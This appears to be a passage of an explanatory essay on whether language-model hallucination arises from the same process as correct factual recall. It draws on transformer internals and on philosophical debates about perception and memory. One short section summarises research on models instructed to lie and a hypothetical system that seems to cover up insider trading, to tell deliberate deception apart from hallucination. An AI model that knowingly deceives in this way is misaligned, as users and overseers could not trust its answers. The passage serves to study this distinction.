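# Is Model Hallucination a Distinct Failure Mechanism or the Same Process as Correct Recall?

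## How a language model answers a factual question, and what counts as a hallucination

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Training on an enormous body of writing stores many facts in the program, so it can often answer questions correctly without searching the web. Sometimes an answer is false but reads just like a true one, and researchers call this a hallucination. They took the word from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is absent. The question of whether true and hallucinated answers have the same origin resembles an old one in the philosophy of perception.

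Hallucination has persisted through several generations of models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses, the most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68 per cent of questions correctly. It answered the rest wrongly or declined to answer.

### From prompt to next word

The correct continuation of the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of" is "Honolulu". Barack Obama is the subject, meaning the person or thing that a factual question is about. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, gets from the subject to the answer.

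The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the eight words here is one token. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, set during training. The program looks up the eight lists and then works only with numbers. In LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from Meta whose internals researchers often study, each list holds 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

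The eight lists then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-3-8B. Each layer updates the list at every word position, and the list that stands at one position after a given layer is the hidden state there. The updates are additions. If x is the hidden state at some position before a layer, the layer computes

x′ = x + attention(x and the hidden states at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

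and x″ goes on to the next layer.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains multiple attention heads that work in parallel. To update the hidden state at "of", a head computes a weight for that position and for each earlier one, and these weights add up to 1. It multiplies the hidden states at those positions by a matrix fixed in training, scales each result by its weight, and adds the sum to the hidden state at "of". A head that puts a weight of 0.7 on "Obama" therefore mostly carries over information from the hidden state at "Obama".

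Attention heads can't use information from later positions, so the hidden states at "Barack Obama" are the same whether the prompt continues with "was born in" or "taught law in". Only the computation at later positions can determine whether the model gives a birthplace or a workplace.

A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It compares the hidden state there with thousands of patterns learned in training. Each pattern that matches adds its own list of numbers to the block's output, scaled by the strength of the match. Some researchers describe this as a memory, with the patterns as keys and the lists as values, which makes feed-forward blocks an obvious place to look for stored facts.

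After the last layer, the next token depends only on the hidden state at the final position, "of". The program multiplies that hidden state by one more matrix and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(logit i) / sum of e^(logit j) over all tokens j

Suppose there were only three candidate tokens, with invented logits of 5 for "Honolulu", 3 for "Chicago" and 0 for "Portland". Their probabilities would be about 88, 12 and 0.6 per cent. The program computes the scores for "Honolulu" and "Chicago" with the same multiplication, and at no step does it check any candidate against the world.

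The program then selects a token, either by always taking the one with the highest score or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. With the probabilities above, a random draw would produce "Chicago" about one time in eight. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates these stages: the tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines the scores, and a selection rule then produces a word. A random draw can therefore produce a false word even when the true one had the highest score. After each selection, the program adds the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the computation for the next.

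### Probes, causal interventions and AUROC

Researchers have two main tools for studying what happens between prompt and answer. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's hidden states. To build a probe for truth, an experimenter gives the model many true and false statements, records the hidden states, trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on new statements. A good result shows that the hidden states differ between the groups. As Ferrando and colleagues point out in their survey, it does not show that the model uses that difference when it answers, and the probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding an answer already present. One check is to train the same probe on scrambled labels and see how well it does.

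In a causal intervention, the experimenter changes or blocks part of the computation and measures how much the output changes. In the Obama prompt, one could stop the last position from attending to the name. If the probability of "Honolulu" then falls sharply, the answer depended on that path. One could also replace a hidden state with the one the model computed for a different prompt. Interventions test cause and effect more directly than probes do, but they can also mislead. Replacing a hidden state with zeros or noise can put the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, and later layers sometimes compensate for the damage, which makes an important part look unimportant.

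Researchers usually score a method for detecting wrong answers by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a detector gives three wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right answers 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. This figure depends heavily on which errors are in the test. The same detector would have an AUROC of 1 if the test left out the wrong answer that scored 0.3, and 0.5 if that were the only wrong answer included.

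### What counts as a factual hallucination

"Hallucination" first had a narrower meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In research on summaries, it came to cover any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. Once models could answer questions without a document, people began using it for false statements in general.

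These senses can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model given a passage that lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination, while someone who studies factual questions would not. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone using the word specify what counts as true, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output is then a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false by the chosen standard. For a plain factual question, the standard is the real world, and the model can draw only on its weights, the numbers fixed in training. One of their examples is the answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which in fact went to Jon Fosse.

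A factual hallucination here is a fluent false answer that a model gives from what it learned in training, with no document supplied. Correct recall is a true answer produced from information stored in the model's weights. The definition of hallucination leaves out what happened inside the model, because requiring, for example, that the model lack the relevant knowledge would settle by definition whether hallucination is a distinct mechanism. Liu and colleagues reserve the word for cases where the model's internal picture of the world is wrong, and exclude cases where the model is unsure but its training rewarded a confident tone. Their formal test cannot separate these cases because it uses only the claims in the output.

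Three other failures resemble hallucination. The nearest is unfaithfulness to a supplied document. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountains, when the original passage places it in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. The model misreported text it had been given, so its stored knowledge need not be at fault. An unfaithful answer can even be true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, includes a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the document places them and answers "Paris", it is unfaithful to the document even though the Olympics did take place in Paris.

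A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training data. If the training text repeatedly credits Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb, a model that does the same has, in a way, recalled correctly. Researchers disagree about whether to call this a hallucination. Huang and colleagues count it as one and call it an "imitative falsehood". Bang and colleagues exclude any answer that the training data support, even if it has since gone out of date. By their definition, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics.

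Separating copied errors from hallucinations makes sense for a question about mechanism, because repeating an error from the training data is no evidence that recall failed. In practice, the two are hard to separate. For example, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) grades answers against Wikidata, a public database of facts, and counts a wrong answer as a hallucination whether or not it appeared in the training data. Experiments of this kind have probably counted some copied errors as hallucinations.

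Copying does not explain all of a model's falsehoods, however. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training would produce falsehoods even if the text contained no errors. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nobody can work out a person's birthday from patterns in other text, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

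The argument relies on a simpler task, sorting valid statements from errors. Any language model can do this by accepting statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of missorting, minus two terms that are small in cases like birthdays. Missorting is unavoidable when the facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors, but it would fail to match the training text, which is what it was trained to do.

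Deliberate deception is different from hallucination. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, use "lying" only for cases in which a model knowingly produces a falsehood to serve some further aim. When they instruct a model to lie about the capital of Australia, "Sydney" begins to appear among its candidate answers. Another model might output "Sydney" by mistake, without any such instruction, and nobody could tell the two apart from the word alone. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a system that flips one coin to determine whether it trades on inside information and another to determine whether it admits to it. A quarter of the time the result looks like a cover-up, even though the system has no intent.

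From here on, "hallucination" without a qualifier means factual hallucination, in which the model gives a false answer without a supplied document, and the answer is neither deliberate deception nor an error copied from its training text.

### Three answers and two explanations

Three completions will serve as running examples:

- "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" → "Chicago". This is true.
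- "Barack Obama was born in the city of" → "Chicago". This is false, but the city has a strong tie to the subject.
- "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" → "Portland". The model has no information about this person, and the city is a guess.

These examples come from Cheang and colleagues, with one correction. In the original, the sentence meant to be true is that Obama *studied* in Chicago. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and went to Chicago to work, later lecturing at the university's law school. This is the same kind of error as the second example, where a real connection between a man and a city is attached to the wrong verb. Changing "studied" to "taught law" makes the sentence true and keeps the comparison, because the same association between Obama and Chicago gives a correct answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to another.

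Researchers agree that all three answers pass through the same layers and the same arithmetic, but they disagree about what happens within them. On one view, a hallucination is a distinct event in which the model has no stored fact to retrieve and some other process produces the answer, leaving a difference in the hidden states that a probe could detect. On the other view, a single process turns learned associations into a probable next word. Whether the answer is true then depends on whether the strongest association happens to fit the question, and the model's internal states need not indicate whether it does.

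## Whether perception and hallucination share a kind

Philosophers of perception have long argued over a parallel question, whether hallucinating something is the same sort of event as seeing it. They sort visual experiences into three groups. In a veridical perception, a person sees a thing as it is. In an illusion, she sees a thing but it looks different from how it is, as when a green object looks red. In a hallucination, she seems to see a thing but isn't seeing anything.

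The hallucinations in this debate are idealised. Suppose Ana sees a lavender bush in a garden. The next day, in a laboratory with no bush, a neuroscientist stimulates her brain to reproduce exactly the same activity. It seems to Ana that she is seeing a lavender bush, and however carefully she attends to her experience, she can't tell that she isn't. The arguments below require only that such a match is possible in principle, which most people on both sides accept.

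### The argument from hallucination

An old argument starts from this possibility and ends with a conclusion about ordinary seeing:

1. Ana can't tell her hallucination apart from seeing the bush.
2. If a person can't tell two experiences apart by attending to them, they have the same nature.
3. So Ana's hallucination has the same nature as her experience of seeing the bush.
4. When she hallucinates, no bush is part of her experience.
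5. So when she sees the bush, it isn't part of her experience either.

Step 3 is the common kind claim, the thesis that a veridical perception and a matching hallucination are the same kind of experience. Steps 1 and 4 only describe the example, so the argument depends on step 2.

The conclusion contradicts naive realism, the view that when Ana sees the bush, the bush itself is part of her experience and helps make it the experience it is. People who accept the argument need another account of what experience consists of. Some have said that Ana is aware of a mental image or "sense datum" in both cases. Today many prefer intentionalism, the view that an experience represents the world as being a certain way, much as a description does, and can be accurate or inaccurate.

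Those who reject the common kind claim are called disjunctivists. The best known is probably M. G. F. Martin, who presents the problem as a conflict between three claims: naive realism, the common kind claim, and the assumption that experiences have only ordinary physical and psychological causes. Speaks (2006), in *Martin's case for disjunctivism*, reconstructs the conflict with Martin's own example of a lavender bush. If all three claims are true, seeing the bush relates Ana to an object, so by the common kind claim hallucinating it must relate her to one too. But the neuroscientist's stimulation was enough to produce the hallucination, so it must also have been enough to produce the object. An object that electrodes can produce in this way is not a bush, and it exists only as long as Ana experiences it. By the common kind claim, she was aware of the same sort of object in the garden, so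 naive realism is false.

Martin keeps naive realism and rejects the common kind claim. Speaks points out that this can look circular. If naive realism includes the claim that no experience of the same fundamental kind could occur without the object seen, then anyone who accepts it has already rejected the common kind claim, and the rest of the argument is unnecessary. Disjunctivists therefore need an independent reason to think that seeing differs in kind from hallucinating.

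### Hinton on seeming to see

J. M. Hinton, who started the modern debate in 1967, had the more modest aim of showing that nobody had justified the assumption of a common kind. He argued that "I seem to see a flash of light" is just a shorter way of saying that one either sees a flash or has the illusion of one. On this reading, the sentence can be true whether or not there was a flash, without referring to an inner event that occurs in both cases. Similarly, "The caller was Ana or her twin" is true if either of them called, and it does not refer to a third person.

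Hinton argued that someone could mistake an illusion for seeing even if the two had nothing in common, because they need only *seem* to have something in common. In his view, his opponents were explaining Ana's inability to find a difference between the two events by crediting her with the ability to detect that they are alike.

Paul Snowdon, himself a disjunctivist, identified a gap in this argument. *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts his point that "X wrote down either 2 or an odd prime" is true exactly when "X wrote down a prime number" is true, even though prime numbers form a single kind. An either-or paraphrase therefore leaves open whether the two alternatives belong together, like 2 and the odd primes, or don't, like Ana and a neutral caller. Snowdon thought Hinton had shown that ordinary talk of seeming doesn't commit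 anyone to a common kind, though it doesn't commit anyone to denying one either.

Scott Sturgeon thinks the common kind claim should be the starting point, because it explains so much. If a rock seems to be flying at Ana's head, she ducks, whether or not there is a rock. Ducking is equally reasonable in both cases. She can't tell which case she is in, and in both she learns what it is like to see a rock coming at her. A single shared state would account for all of this. Disjunctivists can explain the ducking without a shared state, because Ana can't tell the difference and so reacts as she would to a real rock. They have more trouble explaining how Ana could learn what seeing is like from a hallucination, if hallucinations lack the felt character of seeing.

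### McDowell on evidence

John McDowell came to disjunctivism from a worry about knowledge. Ana can't tell the garden from the laboratory, so one might conclude that the difference between them lies wholly outside her point of view. If it does, and if nothing outside her point of view can strengthen her grounds for a belief, then her grounds for believing there is a bush are no better when she sees it than when she hallucinates it.

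McDowell rejects the first step of this argument. On his view, when it appears to Ana that there is a bush, either this is a mere appearance or the fact that there is a bush is manifest to her. If the fact is manifest, it is part of her point of view and can support her belief. McDowell accepts that Ana is then not an infallible authority on her own mind, a consequence many people dislike. She can know that a bush appears to be there without knowing which kind of appearance she is having.

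Crispin Wright objects that a sceptic could accept all of this and still ask what entitles Ana to believe that she is in the garden. McDowell answers that he set out to remove one argument for thinking that she couldn't know this, not to prove that she is there. He seems to have removed that argument.

It is less clear that he needed disjunctivism about experience to do it. *Epistemological disjunctivism* is the view that seeing gives a person better evidence than a matching hallucination does. Snowdon asked why a single basic sort of inner experience couldn't provide different evidence depending on its causes. Two letters with identical wording provide different evidence if one comes from Ana's bank and the other from a fraudster. Ludwig and Thalabard argue that one can deny that seeing is a relation to its object and still hold that seeing provides reasons that guarantee the truth of a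 belief and are available to reflection.

Whether this is stable depends on one's theory of justification. Someone who thinks causes outside the mind can affect how well justified a belief is can accept it easily, but someone who thinks justification depends entirely on how things are from the inside may need the experiences themselves to differ.

Timothy Williamson offers a way to keep much of what McDowell wanted. When Ana sees that there is a bush, she *knows* that there is one. Williamson treats this knowing as a mental state in its own right, which nobody can be in if there is no bush. He denies that it can be broken down into an inner experience plus favourable facts about the surroundings. He still allows that its appearing to Ana that there is a bush can be the same mental state in the garden and the laboratory, whether or not she succeeds in seeing one.

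### Martin's argument from modesty

Martin thinks perception and hallucination differ in more than the evidence they provide. He argues that when Ana reflects on seeing the bush, the bush itself seems to be present in her experience, and that naive realism describes this best. He admits that a hallucination would seem the same to her, so she must be wrong about the hallucination when she reflects on it. But if naive realism is false, she is wrong in this way about all her visual experiences. Martin prefers naive realism because it attributes fewer mistakes to her. Knight replies in *Disjunctivism unmotivated* that this treatment of hallucination undercuts the appeal to how experience seems, which was the original reason for being a naive realist.

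Martin's argument from modesty starts with the question of what makes something a visual experience of a bush. His own answer is deliberately minimal. An experience qualifies if the person couldn't tell it, by reflection, from seeing a bush. His opponents think that more is required, and that every such experience has some positive property R, perhaps a sense datum or a certain representational content.

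Martin counts an event that lacks R as an experience of a bush if Ana couldn't tell it from seeing one. His opponents could refuse to, but this seems arbitrary, since to Ana the event is just like seeing a bush. Or they could say that such an event is impossible, but then they must assume that a careful person always notices R when it is present and never thinks they have found it when it is absent. Martin thinks this credits people with implausible powers of introspection. He claims only to have moved the burden of proof to defenders of the common kind claim, not to have refuted it.

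Siegel (2004), in *Indiscriminability and the Phenomenal*, attacks both halves of this argument, starting with the thin definition. Looking at a virtual-reality version of M. C. Escher's impossible staircase is surely a visual experience. Yet nobody could accurately see such a staircase, so there is no accurate perception that the experience could be mistaken for.

Animals that can't make judgements pose a different problem. Williamson proposed that two experiences are indiscriminable for someone who can't activate the knowledge that they are distinct. A creature that makes no judgements can never do this, so all its experiences would be indiscriminable. If that were enough to make experiences the same, a dog that couldn't judge would have the same experience looking at its dinner as looking at a cat. Martin replied that *we* can judge the dog's experiences to be different. Siegel answers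 that the definition concerned what the subject could find out by reflection, and that it's unclear what it would mean for us to reflect on the dog's behalf.

Siegel also thinks that Martin exaggerates what his opponents must assume. She calls the assumption about introspection "Hefty" and distinguishes two versions of it. In the demanding version, people can learn through introspection what experience is made of, such as sense data. This is very implausible, because philosophers who disagree about sense data presumably don't have different inner lives. In the weaker version, people can always tell experiences from other events but needn't know what makes them different, just as a wine taster might separate two grapes without knowing any chemistry. Martin's objections work against the demanding version, but his opponents need only the weaker one.

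This seems right, and it leaves the burden of proof about where it was. But Siegel concedes that Martin's notion is hard to replace. The whole dispute is about *matching* hallucinations, and if being unable to tell a hallucination from a perception isn't what makes the two match, it isn't obvious what does.

### How much has to differ

Disjunctivists allow that seeing and hallucinating have something in common, since both are at least cases of seeming to see something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways of stating what they deny.

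Martin's version is about fundamental kinds. He assumes that for any mental event there is a most specific answer to "What is it?", and that this answer gives the event's essence. For Ana in the garden the answer is "seeing a lavender bush", and nothing of that kind can happen in the laboratory. Her two experiences may still share less specific kinds, just as a whale and a bat are both mammals. Alex Byrne and Heather Logue doubt that naive realists need a claim about essences. A naive realist could hold that the bush is a constituent of Ana's experience and leave open what the experience essentially is.

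A weaker formulation requires only that seeing have some mental feature that hallucinating can't have. A disjunctivist therefore has to claim more than the kind of difference that separates a true belief from a false one. If Ana believes that it is raining and the rain stops, her belief becomes false, but most philosophers would say that her state of mind hasn't changed. Michael Tye's view meets the requirement. He thinks both experiences represent the same cluster of properties, and that the content of each has a slot for an object. The bush fills the slot when Ana sees it in the garden, and the slot is empty when she hallucinates in the laboratory. What the experience is like for her depends on the cluster of properties, so it can be exactly the same in both cases.

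Such views face a problem. If the particular bush is part of the content of Ana's experience, and a difference in content makes a difference in mental kind, then replacing the bush overnight with an identical one would give her a different kind of experience the next morning. Tyler Burge, among others, denies that such differences in content always make a difference in mental kind.

The strongest of the three formulations is that seeing and hallucinating have no mental element in common. Byrne and Logue reserve the name "metaphysical disjunctivism" for this view, although other writers use the name more loosely. The strongest formulation rules out both Tye's shared cluster of properties and the shared appearance that Williamson accepts. Epistemological disjunctivism does not require any of the three formulations, unless one adds that a difference in evidence must come from a difference in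 the experience.

### The causal argument

Howard Robinson's causal argument against disjunctivism has two premises. The first is that a neuroscientist could in principle reproduce the brain activity that occurs when Ana sees the bush. The second is that the same immediate cause always has the same immediate effect. So Ana would have the same experience in the laboratory that she had in the garden.

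Disjunctivists usually deny that the same immediate cause must have the same effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Disjunctivism* explains why with an example adapted from Fred Dretske. If forgers build an exact copy of the machine that prints a country's banknotes, the notes they print are still counterfeit, because whether a piece of paper is money depends on more than the machine that printed it. Likewise, a naive realist will say that the bush is a constituent of Ana's experience in the garden as well as one of its causes, so brain activity alone could not produce the same experience.

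The reply shows that the principle has exceptions, but it may not protect every kind of disjunctivism. A perfect forgery still has the same paper and ink as a real note. Some of Robinson's allies, such as A. D. Smith, therefore restrict the principle to the *sensory character* of an experience, which they take to depend on the brain alone. If they are right, a disjunctivist can still say that perception and hallucination differ in their constituents or in the evidence they provide, but cannot say that they differ in what they are like.

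Moran points out in *Naïve Realism, Hallucination, and Causation* that the naive realist's answer also needs a repair. Suppose the neuroscientist stimulates Ana's brain while a real lavender bush happens to stand in front of her. The right brain activity occurs and a suitable bush is present, but she is still hallucinating. Philosophers call this a veridical hallucination, because the experience happens to match the scene. So the bush must not only be there but also cause her experience in the normal way, through light and her eyes.

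### Screening off

A modified form of the causal argument is harder to rebut. Perhaps seeing a bush requires a bush, but hallucinating one seems to require only the right brain activity. That same activity occurs when Ana really sees the bush. So when she sees it in the garden, she has the same kind of experience as when she hallucinates in the laboratory, possibly along with something extra.

Martin saw that this threatens the naive realist's reason for bringing in the bush. In the laboratory, the hallucinatory kind of experience fully explains why it seems to Ana that she sees lavender. If it also occurs in the garden, it should explain the same thing there. The shared state then "screens off" the bush, meaning that once we know about the state, knowing about the bush adds nothing to the explanation. A naive realist could insist that the state and the bush both explain how things seem,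 but then every ordinary perception would have two complete explanations for how things seem, which most philosophers find hard to accept.

Martin's answer is *negative disjunctivism*. He accepts that the hallucinatory kind of experience also occurs when someone really sees the bush in the garden, but says that being of this kind consists only in being impossible to tell, by reflection, from seeing a bush. This shared property can't make seeing the bush redundant as an explanation, because the property explains things only by its relation to seeing. An unattended bag at an airport sets off a security alert whether or not it contains a bomb, but only because some unattended bags do. In the same way, Martin thinks, a man with a fear of spiders shrieks at a hallucinated spider because he can't tell the hallucination from seeing a spider, and seeing one would make him shriek.

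This deals with the logic of the objection, but it leaves a strange account of hallucination. Something vivid is happening to Ana in the laboratory, and Martin says only that she can't tell it from perception. Speaks complains that this doesn't satisfactorily explain *why* she can't tell. William Fish, another negative disjunctivist, tries to give a fuller account, on which a hallucination matches seeing a bush if it has the same effects on belief and behaviour, and has no felt character of its own. Siegel objected, in later work that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that a sick animal might hallucinate and do nothing at all. Fish would then have nothing to identify the hallucination by.

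*Positive disjunctivists* hold that hallucination has a nature of its own. Mark Johnston, whose view is a borderline case of disjunctivism, proposes that in the laboratory Ana is aware of a "sensible profile", a complex of colours, shapes and relations that nothing in front of her has. In the garden she is aware of a bush that has them. When she hallucinates, then, she is aware of part of what she is aware of when she sees. This account is much more informative than Martin's, but it is open to the screening-off objection again. If brain activity alone is enough to make her aware of the profile in the laboratory, it should be enough in the garden. Robinson doubted that the effect of a brain state could depend on how the state came about.

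In *The "screening-off" argument for epistemic disjunctivism*, Benj Hellie argues that Martin's case for the purely negative view has a gap, because Martin assumes that a mental property that depends partly on the surroundings can have only one inner basis. If that is false, matching hallucinations could have positive natures of several different sorts, and hallucination need not be a single kind.

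Moran rejects the objection's starting assumption that the hallucinatory kind of experience occurs in the garden. He argues that a hallucination, by its nature, has an abnormal cause. Similarly, skin damage is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so a burn from a kettle isn't sunburn, however similar the skin looks. Since seeing requires a normal causal chain from the object and hallucinating requires an abnormal one, no experience can be both. Moran can then give any positive account of hallucination.

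This is neat, and it fits the intuition that hallucination is vision gone wrong. But Moran also accepts that the same brain state guarantees the same felt character, whatever its history. An opponent could therefore drop the word "hallucinatory" and restate the argument in terms of the brain state. If the brain state is enough to settle what Ana's experience is like, it may be unclear what is left for the bush to explain.

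Burge argues that disjunctivism, on which accurate and inaccurate perceptions share no common kind of perceptual state, conflicts with perceptual psychology. On his account, the science explains how the visual system gets from patterns of stimulation, such as light on the retina, to a perceptual state, and this explanation depends on the same stimulation producing the same kind of state. Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, defends epistemological disjunctivism against this charge. According to Subotić (2023), in *Misfiring*, Goldhaber also traces Burge's hostility to disjunctivism to Burge's assumptions about human rationality.

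Burge's objection is strongest against those who deny that perception and hallucination share any mental element. It is weaker against Martin, who allows shared kinds as long as they aren't fundamental, and it doesn't obviously undermine the claim that seeing gives better evidence. Psychologists can group two states together because the visual system produces them in the same way, without taking a view on whether the two justify a belief equally well.

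### Indistinguishable experiences and unequal success

Step 2 of the original argument, from "she can't tell them apart" to "they have the same nature", has a problem that doesn't depend on naive realism. Siegel describes three red swatches that differ slightly in hue. A person can't tell the first from the second, or the second from the third, but she can tell the first from the third. Many philosophers think such cases exist, although probably with more than three swatches. If swatches she can't tell apart had to look exactly the same, the first would look exactly like the second and the second exactly like the third, so the first and third would look the same too. Since they don't, at least one of the neighbouring pairs must differ in a way she can't detect.

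This means that being indistinguishable from the inside doesn't prove that two experiences are of the same kind. Anyone who believes in a common kind has to argue for it on other grounds, such as shared causes or the explanations that Sturgeon and Burge have in mind. The swatch case doesn't establish disjunctivism, though, because, as Siegel says, the experiences of all three swatches could still belong to one fundamental kind, such as experiences that represent a colour.

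Inferring a difference of process from a difference in success is just as risky. In the garden Ana sees the bush and knows that it is there, and in the laboratory she does neither, although her brain does the same thing on both days. One could answer that the process includes the whole chain of causes, which began with a bush on one day and an electrode on the other. Theories of remembering face a similar choice about how far back a process extends. But even the whole chain can stay the same while success varies. Suppose the neuroscientist stimulates Ana's brain while a real lavender bush stands in front of her closed eyes. Her experience is accurate, by luck. If someone carries the bush out of the room, her experience becomes inaccurate, but every step that produces it, from the electrode onwards, stays the same.

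## What "the same process" could mean: lessons from theories of memory

When Ana sees a lavender bush, the bush is in front of her. A language model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" has only the prompt and its trained weights to draw on. In this respect it is more like someone remembering a fact than someone looking at a bush.

Philosophers of memory try to explain what separates remembering from merely seeming to remember. Truth isn't enough, because an apparent memory can be true by accident. Causal theorists think the difference lies in where the apparent memory came from, while simulation theorists think it lies in whether the process that produced it tends to get things right.

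### The causal theory

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed the causal theory of memory in 1966. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) retells one of their cases. Kent is in a car accident, and a second accident soon afterwards erases his memory of the first. A hypnotist then makes him believe he was in an accident at a certain time and place, and the description happens to fit the first accident. Kent's belief is true, and he seems to remember the accident. But he doesn't remember it, because nothing he experienced at the time contributes to what he now believes.

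On the causal theory, an experience has to leave a memory trace in the person, and that trace has to help produce the later memory. It isn't enough for the event to cause the memory in some other way. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, imagines a man who sees an accident involving a red car but stores nothing about it. The police set up a roadblock because of the accident, so he walks home by a different route, passes a hypnotist's office and has himself hypnotised. The hypnotist happens to implant a memory of just such an accident. The accident caused this memory, but only by way of the roadblock.

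Bernecker's version of the theory also covers remembered facts, such as the year of John F. Kennedy's assassination, so it suits language models better than a theory of remembered experiences would. His test for remembering is whether the person, had they originally taken in something different, would now seem to remember that instead. In his example, Jane has severe depression that distorts her memory, so that she later remembers friendly people as unfriendly. She meets Jennifer, who really is unfriendly, and afterwards seems to remember this. Her belief is true, and the meeting helped to cause it. But she would have formed the same belief if Jennifer had been charming, so Bernecker denies that she remembers.

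Bernecker calls an apparent memory that fails this test a confabulation. Doctors use that word for the stories some patients produce to fill gaps in their memory, without intending to deceive. Many medical definitions require the stories to be false, but Bernecker's does not.

A causal theorist also has to distinguish remembering something after a reminder from merely repeating the reminder. To do this, Bernecker requires the trace to be an indispensable part of what produces the memory. The same problem arises when testing whether a language model recalls a fact. If the prompt is "Barack Obama, a native of Honolulu, was born in the city of", the model can copy the answer from the prompt, so a correct output is not evidence of recall.

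### The word-list effect and true confabulations

Psychologists can produce false memories by having people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Later, people often remember "sleep", which fits the theme but wasn't on the list. This is called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) effect, and it routinely occurs in healthy people.

Sarah Robins, a causal theorist whose account Michaelian discusses, points out that this error depends on a success, because only someone who had retained the theme of the list would come up with "sleep" rather than "violin". She contrasts it with "lost in the mall" experiments, in which psychologists lead people to remember an event that never happened, so those people can't have retained anything from it. Robins calls the word-list error *misremembering* and the mall error *confabulation*, and compares them to illusion and hallucination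 in perception.

Robins thinks that two familiar views of memory can't explain misremembering. If memory were an archive, errors would come from damage to the archive, but in the word-list experiments storage worked. Other theorists hold that a single process constructs a plausible version of the past each time we remember, producing both accurate memories and errors. Robins objects that this view doesn't distinguish a person who kept the theme of a real list from a person who made up an event. The dispute about language models has almost the same structure.

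Robins sorts apparent memories by whether they are accurate and whether the person retained information from the event. She suggests that an accurate memory with no retained information is a case of relearning, as when someone reads about an event in an old diary and believes she remembers it. Michaelian replies that such a memory could just as well be a *veridical confabulation*, one that happens to be true. Bernecker gives the example of a patient who has lost access to the facts of his own life and, when asked his age, makes up a number that is correct, though the same process could as easily have produced a wrong one.

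### A table for model answers

With training text in place of past experience, and information stored in the weights in place of memory traces, the same two questions sort a model's answers:

| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Stored information about the subject produces the answer | Correct recall: Obama taught law in Chicago | Associated hallucination: Obama was born in Chicago |
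| Such information plays little or no part | Lucky correct answer: Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, if she was | Unassociated hallucination: Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, if she wasn't |

A hallucination is associated if the false answer depends strongly on what the model learned about the subject, as the false memory of "sleep" depends on the list, and unassociated if it depends little on the subject. A copied falsehood, such as the one about Edison and the light bulb, would be associated if it counted as a hallucination.

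A lucky correct answer is a true answer that the model reaches without stored information to support it. In the bottom row of the table, the model may do the same thing in both cells, and one answer is lucky and the other a hallucination only because of where Johnston was born. A grader would count the lucky answer as a success. This is a problem for experiments that compare a model's right answers with its wrong ones, because some of the right answers are guesses. On a yes-or-no test, about half of all blind guesses would be correct.

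Jane's case shows that a correct answer in the top left cell can also be lucky. Suppose a model outputs "Chicago" whenever a prompt asks for a city connected with Obama. It is then right about where he taught, and stored information about him produced the answer, but it is right only in the way that Jane is right about Jennifer. If the training text had placed his teaching in Boston and kept all his other ties to Chicago, the model would still have answered "Chicago". The answer is lucky because the stored information doesn't support it. So a model that gives both Chicago answers in the table may not have recalled where Obama taught.

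### The simulation theory

Michaelian's simulation theory holds that remembering is a kind of imagining, and that it doesn't require a trace of the remembered event. A person uses the same system to picture last week's dinner and next week's. In both cases, the system puts together a plausible scene from information gathered on many occasions. The scene of last week's dinner may include information from the dinner itself, and often does, but it doesn't have to. It counts as a memory if the system that produced it is reliable, meaning the system tends to produce mostly accurate scenes.

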